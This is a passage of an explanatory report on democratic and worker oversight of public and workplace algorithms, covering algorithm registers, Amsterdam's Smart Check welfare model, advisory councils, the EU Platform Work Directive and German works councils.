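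For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands. Some came from organisations that keep registers, others from oversight authorities and watchdog groups. Authorities disclosed selectively, and the watchdogs didn't find the registers useful. But she found that registers may discipline the organisations that keep them. According to Peljto and colleagues' summary of her results, filling in an entry makes civil servants ask whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage the risks. She calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

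Kari Spijker of the ACM, the Dutch consumer and markets authority, describes a similar effect in an interview with NL Digital Government. The ACM had to decide what counted as an algorithm before it could register any, and it learned more about what it was using. This is useful because an authority can't monitor a system it doesn't know it has. But the evidence comes mostly from what officials and close observers say about the process, and nobody has shown that it leads to fewer wrongful decisions about applicants.

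*Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028*, the framework that Versteeg (2025) put to Rotterdam's council, gives city staff a more detailed register than it gives the public. The internal register includes systems still in development and the names of the people responsible for them. The public register covers only systems in use, so residents who rely on it will hear of a new system too late to influence the decision to adopt it. Adding planned systems to the public register would take little work, since the city already records them internally.

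### Testing a system from outside

People can also find faults without waiting for an authority to describe them. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photo previews often favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted test images and compared the results in public. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most previews. The following year, Twitter invited people to compete to find further biases in the same software (*WeAudit*, 2025).

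Researchers make such tests more systematic by controlling what goes in and recording what comes out. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, describes two common methods. Automated accounts can imitate users with chosen interests and ages, or human volunteers can use the platform and share what they see. Either way, the auditors first choose a question, then design the profiles and actions that could answer it. Most such audits have covered a few platforms in Western countries, and they often simplify the people they imitate.

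Affected people can contribute more than their data. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a paper on search results, argues that professional auditors may have an incentive not to challenge the status quo and that a wider group can notice harms that technical benchmarks miss. *MonitrLLM* (2026) proposes a way for communities to evaluate language models, which includes recording what users were trying to do and whether they think they succeeded. It cites a 2022 study by Lam and colleagues in which people without technical training led investigations of a whole system when they had help forming hypotheses and collecting and presenting evidence.

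That help seems essential. According to *WeAudit*, companies often recruit auditors through crowdsourcing platforms but struggle to guide them towards productive tests or turn their findings into something developers can use. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes auditing tools designed with educators in Hawaiʻi, makes a similar criticism and notes that little work has gone into tools for particular communities. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) adds that participants often disagree and may reason from "folk theories", informal beliefs about how a system works.

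A folk theory can still be a good place to start. Suppose some of the welfare adviser's four refused clients in the invented city believe the model penalises cleaners, and others believe it penalises people with foreign surnames. The adviser can't test these ideas as Twitter users did, because sending the city false applications would be dishonest and probably illegal. But the city could give her a test copy of the model, which would score invented applications without affecting anyone's payment.

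She enters two applications that are identical except that in one, an employer reports a month late. If the model flags only that one, the timing made the difference, provided the model always gives the same application the same score. With a language model, whose answers can vary, she would have to repeat the test many times. She then changes only the occupation, and after that only the surname. If neither affects the score in any of her cases, the clients' theories look less likely, although a surname might still affect the score in combination with something else.

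Suppose the late report triggers a flag in 12 of 20 such pairs. That is enough for the adviser to make a useful complaint. She can send the department both versions of each application, the scores, the date and the version of the model, so that its engineers can repeat the test. She can also include an account of what a late payment did to her four clients. The result doesn't mean that 60% of real applicants with late reports get flagged, because she made up the cases.

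She can learn no more from a test copy. Someone has to search the department's files for late reports to find out how many people the fault has affected, and compare reviewers' decisions with applicants' payslips to find out whether the reviewers correct the flags. *Access Denied* (2025) argues that the needs of an audit should determine what the auditors can see, and that limited access makes audits less legitimate and less effective. It also says there have been relatively few successful outside audits of algorithms. If the city offers only the test copy, the audit can address only the first of the adviser's questions. The department could then truthfully announce that it had passed an independent test, even though the other questions had not been tested.

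### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

An authority can have good reasons not to publish everything. For example, the developer may lose business if a competitor obtains its model. But claimants rarely need the model. Error rates, overrides and complaints describe the city's own decisions, so there seems to be little reason for the developer to keep them secret. The city should make sure the contract lets it publish this information and provide a test copy before it signs, because it will have less bargaining power afterwards.

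Privacy is a stronger objection, even to publishing totals. Suppose the city announces that it wrongly refused 40 people last year (again illustrative). It withholds the figure for a group of four applicants, in case somebody recognises them, but publishes the figures for all the other groups, which add up to 37. Anyone can subtract and learn that the city wrongly refused three of the four. The city could avoid this by merging small groups into larger ones, but then the public could no longer see that the model was wrong about three-quarters of the people in one small group.

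Officials also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. The risk depends on what people learn and whether they can exploit it. If a city revealed that it never checks claims below €300 a month, a dishonest applicant could claim €299. If it revealed that late payroll reports trigger flags, honest applicants could attach their payslips, while dishonest ones would gain little. The city can therefore publish the kinds of information the model uses and its error rates, and keep a few exact cut-offs secret. Random checks on applications that the model passed would also make gaming riskier. Amsterdam disclosed its Smart Check model for screening welfare applications, so concern about fraud need not rule out openness.

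Some information has to stay confidential, but the city could still let an ombudsman, or an expert chosen by claimants' groups, examine individual files and the figures for small groups under a duty of confidentiality. Privacy-enhancing technologies, which *Access Denied* discusses in connection with audits, could reduce the exposure further, for example by letting an auditor run calculations on the files and receive only the totals. The public can know that an entry exists even when it is sensitive. Mushkani's atlas of participatory AI projects, for instance, accepts requests to redact a record or restrict its disclosure.

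A representative who is given confidential access to the evidence may be unable to tell the people she represents what she saw. If she says only that she is satisfied, they have to take her word for it, and if she is worried, the department might use the confidentiality agreement to silence her. The agreement should let her publish conclusions such as "the model wrongly flags people with two employers at twice the average rate" without the department's approval. The department could ask her to remove details that identify an applicant or reveal a secret cut-off, and somebody independent of both should settle any dispute within a fixed time.

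## Standing councils and the power to stop a system

A representative who finds a fault in the files still depends on the department to fix it, and if the department invited her for a single audit, she may have left before it replies. A standing council is a body with continuing membership that reviews AI systems on behalf of affected people. Its members can ask a year later what the department did with their advice. Their powers determine how they can respond to a bad answer.

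### From the agenda to the renewal

Amsterdam's former Participation Council is an example of such a body. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), a city ordinance, let it advise the city's executive on any policy affecting benefit recipients, from preparation to evaluation, whether or not the executive had asked. A member who heard about a new scoring model could therefore raise it herself. The council met the department's director every two months and the responsible alderman, a member of the executive, twice a year. A third of the members could demand extra meetings with the director.

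The director had to supply information in good time, and the public could read the papers for these meetings. The executive had to consider the council's advice explicitly, but the ordinance did not require a written reply. The council had four weeks to respond to a request and could extend that once, by up to four more weeks. The executive did not consider advice that arrived late. Eight weeks is a short time for benefit recipients on an expenses allowance to assess a model that data scientists have spent years building, so a council like this needs to see a project early.

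At least a third of the 15 seats were reserved for recipients sitting as individuals, and organisations nominated candidates for the rest. The executive had to ensure that no recipient was disadvantaged for serving, which matters to anyone afraid of criticising the office that pays their benefits. The council could not advise on individual cases. Under a similar rule in the invented city, the cleaner couldn't ask the council to reverse her refusal, but she could tell it that late payroll reports trigger flags.

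The invented city should also decide in advance when some reviews will happen, instead of relying on somebody to notice a problem. The council could review the model before the department signs the contract, when the developer replaces it, when the department wants to use new data or a new threshold, and whenever its two-year approval expires.

A council's advice is harder to misread if it answers a set question. Oakland, California, has a Privacy Advisory Commission that reviews the city's surveillance technology. Draft minutes in its *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026) record a motion to send a report to the city council with a finding that the technology's benefits to the community outweigh its costs and that civil liberties are safe. A department can quote from a page of mixed comments as if they were support, but that is harder to do with a finding that the costs outweigh the benefits.

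### Six powers and the Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much of a decision an authority has handed over to a democratic process. They took the idea partly from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the machine. Their "Democracy Levels" are:

- L0: the authority decides alone.
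- L1: a democratic process informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- L2: the process produces a decision that is ready to carry out. It takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand.
- L3: the decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed remit.
- L4: the authority commits itself in advance to starting a binding process whenever a given condition occurs.
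- L5: democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes, under a system of checks and balances.

A council's possible powers correspond only roughly to these levels.

| Power | What it would mean in the invented city | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | The department sends the council its error forecasts before launch | L0 |
| To advise | The council recommends a higher threshold, and the department decides what to do | L1 |
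| To require a reasoned reply | The department must publish its reasons for keeping the old threshold | L1 |
| To co-decide | The threshold changes only if the department and the council agree | None |
| To suspend | The council can switch the model off for 60 days | L3, for those 60 days |
| To veto | The model can't run without the council's consent | L3, or L4 if consent lapses on a fixed date and a new vote follows automatically |

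A written reply gives journalists, courts and elected councillors a text to examine, but it transfers no power to the council, because the department can write that it considered the advice and disagrees. Co-decision has no level of its own because the scale measures whether the authority can override the process, and under co-decision each side can block the other. The table also has no row for L2, under which the council would draft the rule and the department could reject it only for a permitted reason. That would help a council whose advice tends to be ignored.

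Baum and Laux's distinction for reviewers also applies to councils. If a council has a veto, the model stays off until members approve it, whereas if it has a power to suspend, the model runs until members stop it. When a council can't gather enough members to meet, only the veto protects applicants.

Ovadya and colleagues don't assume that a higher level is better. They also ask whether participants represent the population, know enough and have time to deliberate, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public accepts the process. Giving binding power to a badly informed body commits everyone to its mistakes. They use Meta's Oversight Board as an example of uneven power. It makes binding decisions about individual posts (L4) but only advises on general policy (L1), and Meta didn't design it to be representative. Amsterdam's council could also advise on policy, but it had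 no say in individual cases.

They see a stronger moral case for giving up power when a decision harms or benefits third parties who can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. A model that can delay someone's rent money meets these conditions, but a tool that sorts the department's post probably doesn't need a council.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's council had only L1 power when it objected to Smart Check, a model for screening benefit applications that the city began designing in 2019. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped the model would flag fewer people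 and find more of the applications with errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The final version scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender and nationality. The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

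City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on benefits since the 1970s, recalled wanting to know whether the model would help or harm her. Two further meetings did not persuade the members, but the developers responded to their criticism by using fewer characteristics and removing age.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, also lists objections to variables such as year of birth and to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The council then stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole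 council would never have backed the project because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

The city went ahead and in May 2022 ran the first version on about a year of recent applications. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results, which the journalists checked with the city's help. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

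Whether a model is biased, and against whom, can depend on the question. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants did it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of applicants with nothing to investigate did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| What share of its flags were wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants did worse on the measure in the last row, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the measure in the first row across groups, so that needless investigations would burden every group equally.

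That choice means the proportion of flags that are wrong will differ between groups unless the model flags both groups equally often, which an accurate model won't do if one group really makes more errors. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags equals the share it flags multiplied by the proportion of those flags that are wrong. If the model flags 50% of one group and 40% of another, and the city wants it to wrongly flag 16% of each, then 32% of the flags must be wrong in the first group and 40% in the second.

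To correct the bias, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had warranted an investigation, and more to cases in which such a person had not. They did the reverse for Western nationalities. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap in the proportion of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and full-time parents fared worse than before compared with other applicants.

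Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model corrected for bias against migrants as a whole might still treat migrant women unfairly, and that bias against such combined groups would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, but the sources disagree about when and how. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would mean the city had no current human results to compare it with.

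The two accounts also disagree about how well the model performed. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, while the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also found that the bias had changed direction, and that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

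The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they published the underlying totals. They suspect that the city set the threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many suspicious cases will tend to flag too many applications. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The journalists had no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

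Both accounts of the bias could be right, because a pilot of this size can't measure it precisely. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Officials couldn't tell from such a result whether the model discriminated.

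De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the pilot. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop it. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". City councillors endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to that autumn.

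The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but its own staff did much of the work and it was unsure of the total. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that their screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

### Who foresaw the problem and who could act on it

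The people who warned about Smart Check, those who measured its faults and the man who ended it were almost entirely separate.

| Who | What they contributed | Power over the project |
|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Objected in March 2022 to age as a risk factor, to the use of personal data and to the lack of democratic control | Advice only |
| City's data team | Found bias against non-Dutch applicants and men in May 2022 | Could change the model |
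| Hans de Zwart | Warned that the correction might leave or create other biases | Advice only |
| Staff evaluating the pilot | Could not rule out discrimination in the live results | Could report to the alderman |
| Alderman | Ended the pilot in November 2023 | Could stop it |
| City council | Learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month set for its launch | Could question the alderman; endorsed his decision in 2024 |

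Van der Vliet told the journalists that a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" her council had opposed the pilot, and the system did turn out much as she feared. But the council did not predict a bias against women or Dutch nationals in its recorded objections, and the city had already removed the variable the council criticised most specifically. The pilot's result also could not prove or refute the council's main argument. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the city processed nearly 1,600 people's data to look for about 48 frauds, and it would have done so even with an unbiased model. Twenty months passed between the council's advice and the alderman's decision, so it's hard to credit the advice with stopping the model. The advice most clearly affected the choice of variables.

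The officials can say that the pilot worked, because they looked for bias, let outsiders examine the model and stopped before making it permanent. They did more than Rotterdam, which told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. But some applicants in the pilot went through investigations they should have been spared. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. That was a strange test, since no pilot of 1,600 applications could provide that certainty and the caseworkers would have failed it too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to the caseworkers was itself a decision in favour of a biased process.

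Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the city had never settled the political questions of what kind of profiling it considered justified and what it meant by bias. By the time councillors heard about the project, staff had worked on it for more than three years, and she felt officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

Her reading fits the sequence of events best. The Participation Council had asked in March 2022 whether the city should be doing this at all, and the city responded by making the model less biased. If officials had asked elected councillors then, the councillors might have approved Smart Check, but they would have decided before real applicants took part and could have compared it with other uses of the money. IJmker recalled discussing such uses with a colleague, including hiring more people to contact residents personally.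 De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

### Oakland and other councils

Oakland's elected city council overruled its privacy advisers. In October 2025 the Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4–2 against a police proposal for number-plate cameras from Flock Safety, according to Piedmont Exedra. A council committee then split 2–2. In December the full council approved a two-year, $2 million contract 7–1, as Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports. The contract also allows privately owned cameras to be connected, so the network can grow after the vote.

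The commission kept its role after losing, and in June 2026 it reviewed the plate readers' annual report, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commissions Agenda* (2026). People consulted only once about the cameras would not have had this chance to ask how the police had used them. A former chair, Brian Hofer, sought a stronger remedy by suing the city in November 2025 over the police department's data sharing, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

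The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for that month lists nine seats: one for each of seven districts, one at-large and one for the mayor's representative. Two of the district seats were vacant. Six people voted on the cameras, so four votes were enough to carry the motion. So few votes are tolerable for advice but would be a weak basis for a veto over a whole city.

Some Dutch cities have set up councils of experts. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, or Algorithm Advisory Council, began work in 2022 and is made up of academics who specialize in algorithms in cities. Groningen has an independent ethics commission that can advise without being asked. Gemeente Groningen's *Hoe zet de gemeente gegevens van het Inlichtingenbureau in* (2023) is the commission's first advice. It covers how the city uses data from a national record-matching agency to enforce benefit rules,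 and was requested by an alderman. Such experts may find a technical fault faster than claimants would, but they don't represent the people whose records the city is matching.

Some aid projects aim to give councils more than an advisory role. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how New York University researchers and local partners are building a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi. In their design, community councils would oversee data practices, model updates and deployment decisions. In the Philippines, a related project with Kalinga State University lets Indigenous communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge.

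According to *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, the meetings in Malawi require travel, translation and payment for participants, and cost more than a typical AI development budget. They are also slow, which is a serious drawback in an emergency. These are early experiments, and the essay gives no example of a council overruling the developers.

None of these cases shows how often authorities follow a council's advice, and even a complete count could mislead. Suppose the invented city's council issues 20 opinions, approving the department's existing plans in 14 and requesting a change in six. If the department carries out the approved plans and makes two of the requested changes, it can announce that it follows its council 80% of the time, even though it made only a third of the changes requested. Amsterdam's record on Smart Check would also look good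 in a simple count, because removing age but refusing to stop would count as following 50% of the advice. A council should therefore publish each request for a change, the department's answer and what happened next, and separate small amendments from advice to stop.

### A council that the city can dissolve

City councillors abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, before they endorsed the end of Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The explanation doesn't mention Smart Check. For the next year, the city was to consult organisations representing benefit recipients, with no ordinance governing how.

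Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up the replacement council. The council has six to 12 members and six weeks to give advice, with the same possible extension of four weeks. City staff now provide more help, including explaining policy questions and drafting opinions as the members wish. This could make serving on the council much easier for someone with two jobs and no committee experience.

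But the members depend more on the executive than before. The executive chose the first members, appoints the chair and can withdraw a member's appointment for poor performance or other serious reasons. Former members of the old council can't join. The official reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes the members who remember the argument over Smart Check. Since October 2025, people whom the executive considers to have relevant experience or expertise can also join. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets a target of at least six members who are recipients or represent recipients' organisations, so they might hold only half the seats on a full council.

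Nothing suggests that the executive has misused these powers, and a council that doesn't function needs reform. But a council that can embarrass a department shouldn't depend on that department for its members and secretary. The invented city could let claimants' organisations choose some members and draw the rest at random. It could also let the council hire its own secretary, fix its budget for several years, and require a public vote of the elected council to abolish the standing council.

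### Should an unelected council hold a veto?

Residents can vote out a city council that makes a bad decision about benefits, but not a panel of 15 claimants and advocates. The panel's members may also care more about preventing needless investigations than about the public budget, which is part of the reason for having them on it. If most residents want a stricter check and the law allows it, a small appointed panel needs a strong justification for refusing.

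A veto also leaves the city's existing practice in place. If the Participation Council had had a veto, Smart Check would probably have ended in March 2022, and nearly 1,600 applicants would have avoided the pilot. But the city reported how Smart Check compared with caseworkers only after the May tests. If the project had ended earlier, the city might never have measured the caseworkers' bias, and women would have continued to face a disproportionate share of wrongful investigations without anyone having the figures.

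Elected politicians often don't make these decisions either, which weakens the democratic objection. In Amsterdam, officials developed the model for more than three years before the city council heard of it, so the practical choice was between unelected staff and unelected claimants. An elected council can also delegate some of its power to another body and take it back later, as it does when it lets an official set the flagging threshold.

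A power to suspend answers most of the objection. Suppose ten of the invented city's 15 members could switch the scoring model off for 60 days, and the elected council had to vote publicly within that time on whether to switch it back on. The claimants could force a decision, but the elected council would make it. If the elected council didn't vote in time, the model would stay off. Otherwise, a department could defeat the suspension by keeping the item off the agenda. During those 60 days, staff would have to process about 1,700 applications without a score.

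Such votes may often end as one did in Oakland, where the city council heard objections for four hours and approved the cameras anyway. Claimants are a small minority in most cities and would probably lose some of these votes, so they would still need the courts when a system is unlawful. But they would gain an early, public decision by people who can lose their seats over it. In Amsterdam, that could have brought the elected council's vote forward by about two years.

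A full veto is easier to defend when its holders own what is at stake. The communities in the Kalinga project are deciding about their own traditional knowledge, and nobody else has an obvious right to digitise it against their will. A full veto is harder to defend over a benefits budget, which belongs to the whole city, but the council there might still hold a veto over a narrow matter, such as whether the department may feed the members' own testimony into the model.

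A council that can stop a system should also be able to stop part of it. If the invented city's model automatically approved straightforward claims as well as flagging doubtful ones, switching it off would delay payments to thousands of people whose claims nobody disputes. The council would protect them better by leaving the approvals running and ordering the department to hide the score from any reviewer considering a refusal.

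## Oversight shared with workers

Workplaces have the most developed legal arrangements for sharing oversight, partly because the rights of trade unions and elected works councils come from laws that the employer didn't write. An employer can't abolish these bodies by its own decision, whereas Amsterdam's city council could abolish the Participation Council with one vote. A company's employees are also a known group who can elect someone to speak for them. Their representatives can demand information, negotiate agreements that the employer has to follow, and go to court if it doesn't. Unions can also put pressure on an employer by calling a strike, while a benefit applicant who refuses to cooperate only loses the money she needs for rent.

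Most of these rights are older than AI. Lawmakers have since extended them to algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, rates workers or recommends whom to dismiss.

### Four duties in the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

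The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on these people. It lets a worker demand reasons whether or not a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR such involvement removes certain protections.

Article 9 requires a platform to disclose in writing "the main parameters that such systems take into account", their relative importance, and "the grounds for decisions to restrict, suspend or terminate the account". Workers get a concise version by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. Their representatives get a comprehensive version before the platform starts using the system, and can ask for it again at any time.

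Article 10 requires the platform to oversee its systems and to evaluate how individual decisions affect people. It must do so "with the involvement of workers' representatives", and "regularly and in any event every two years". The staff who carry out the oversight need "competence, training and authority", including the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. The reviewer in the invented city, who has to answer for every overpayment, has no such protection. Any decision to suspend or close an account "shall be taken by a human being".

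Article 11 gives the individual a right to an explanation and to a contact person who can discuss the decision. For a suspension, the platform must also give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated reply" within two weeks.

Article 13 requires platforms to inform and consult representatives about any decision "likely to lead to the introduction of" such a system, or to "substantial changes" in how the platform uses it. The representatives may be "assisted by an expert of their choice" where they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. If the workers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly, but it doesn't have to consult them.

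The directive also bans some uses of personal data, such as processing it to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in a strike. A platform must ask workers and their representatives for their views when it assesses the risks to workers' data. By contrast, the AI Act mentions consultation for its impact assessment only in the preamble.

### Who met the deadline

A directive binds governments, which have to turn it into national law. Until they do, a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*; Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

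Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries on 1 December. Lithuania's parliament voted that same day, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, and 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the changes apply from January. Estonia's law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and makes those decisions easier to challenge, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026).

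Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and that Malta and Cyprus already had rules giving platform workers employment status. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Governments that delay further risk a fine from the EU's Court of Justice, which last year fined Germany €34 million for delaying a whistleblower law.

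### A suspended courier

Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers, or about one in seven of all those surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

Suppose a courier works for a food delivery app in a country where the directive is in force (the company and its figures are invented). Whenever he marks an order as delivered, the app compares his phone's position with the customer's address. After three mismatches in a month, the software suspends his account for suspected fraud. But phone location is often inaccurate among tall buildings, and he had delivered the food each time.

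If the software acted alone, the company has broken Article 10. If an employee clicked "confirm", it's less clear whether the company broke it, because the directive doesn't define how much the human has to do. The courier could cite the Amsterdam appeal court, which wanted proof that the involvement of Uber's reviewers was more than symbolic.

He can demand written reasons on the day of the suspension. If the letter lists the three deliveries, he can respond with the customers' messages thanking him for the food, whereas "suspected fraud" alone would give him nothing he could disprove. He can then ask for a review.

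The two deadlines run from different dates. The company must reply within two weeks of his request, but if the suspension infringed his rights, it must correct the decision within two weeks of the suspension. If he takes five days to gather his evidence, a reply on day 19 would be on time, but a correction that day would be five days late. Article 11 also doesn't require the company to reopen the account while it reviews the case. If he earns €450 a week, a two-week suspension costs him €900. Reopening the account won't recover that money, and he may have to claim it separately under Article 18, which covers compensation.

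His union can learn more because Article 20 requires the company to give couriers a private way to contact each other and their representatives. Suppose 30 suspended couriers contact the union, and 21 of them work mainly in two districts with tall buildings. The union can confirm from the company's Article 9 documents that three mismatches lead to suspension. But couriers who contact a union may not be typical, and Article 9 doesn't require the company to reveal how many people it suspended in each district.

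The evaluation under Article 10 is the representatives' best chance to get those numbers. Suppose it shows this for the past six months:

| | Two districts with tall buildings | Rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 450 | 1,050 |
| Suspended for mismatches | 72 (16%) | 48 (4.6%) |
| Had in fact delivered the food | 60 | 8 |

The company must now change the system. Once an evaluation finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, Article 10 requires the company to take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which can include modifying the software or no longer using it. Article 11 imposes the same duty after a single wrongful decision, so the courier's own case should be enough. The cleaner's appeal in the invented city could achieve less, because the department could pay her without changing the model.

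The representatives can't order a particular repair, so the company might choose to allow a larger distance, or to ignore a mismatch when the customer confirms delivery. If the company does nothing, the union can go to court on the couriers' behalf, and the court can order the company to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

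Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rider on his own would have noticed only that he was getting fewer shifts.

The case is harder if a subcontractor employs the courier. Under the directive, he should get the same level of protection, but Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, points out that because the platform runs the software, it would have to do the review, even though it has no contract with him. Subcontracting is a current issue in German food delivery. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a suggestion by the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, to require platforms to employ their workers directly.

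### The consent of German works councils

Germany missed the deadline, but it gives many employees a stronger right. They can elect a works council to represent them within the company, and section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation).

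According to the law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to include any device suitable for monitoring. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so this can include an AI tool that the employer bought for another purpose.

Under co-determination, the employer can act only if the works council agrees, as Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains. If they can't agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chair or the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only if the others are tied. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, so a works council can delay and reshape a system but can't be sure of keeping it out. The employer pays the committee's costs.

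A council may bring in an expert when it needs one for its work. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, so the employer can no longer dispute the need. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details.

A signed agreement binds the employer directly. On matters that the committee could decide, the agreement continues to apply after it expires until a new one replaces it, so an employer can't escape limits on monitoring by letting it lapse.

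The AI Act gives workers much less. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the workers concerned before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes that the duty applies only to high-risk systems.

| | Platform Work Directive | German Works Constitution Act, section 87 | AI Act, Article 26(7) |
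|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Systems that monitor platform workers or take or support decisions about them | Technology suitable for monitoring employees | High-risk AI at the workplace |
| Representatives' role | Receive information, give their views, take part in evaluations | Agree or refuse | Receive information |
| If they object | The platform can go ahead after consulting them | The conciliation committee decides | The employer can go ahead |
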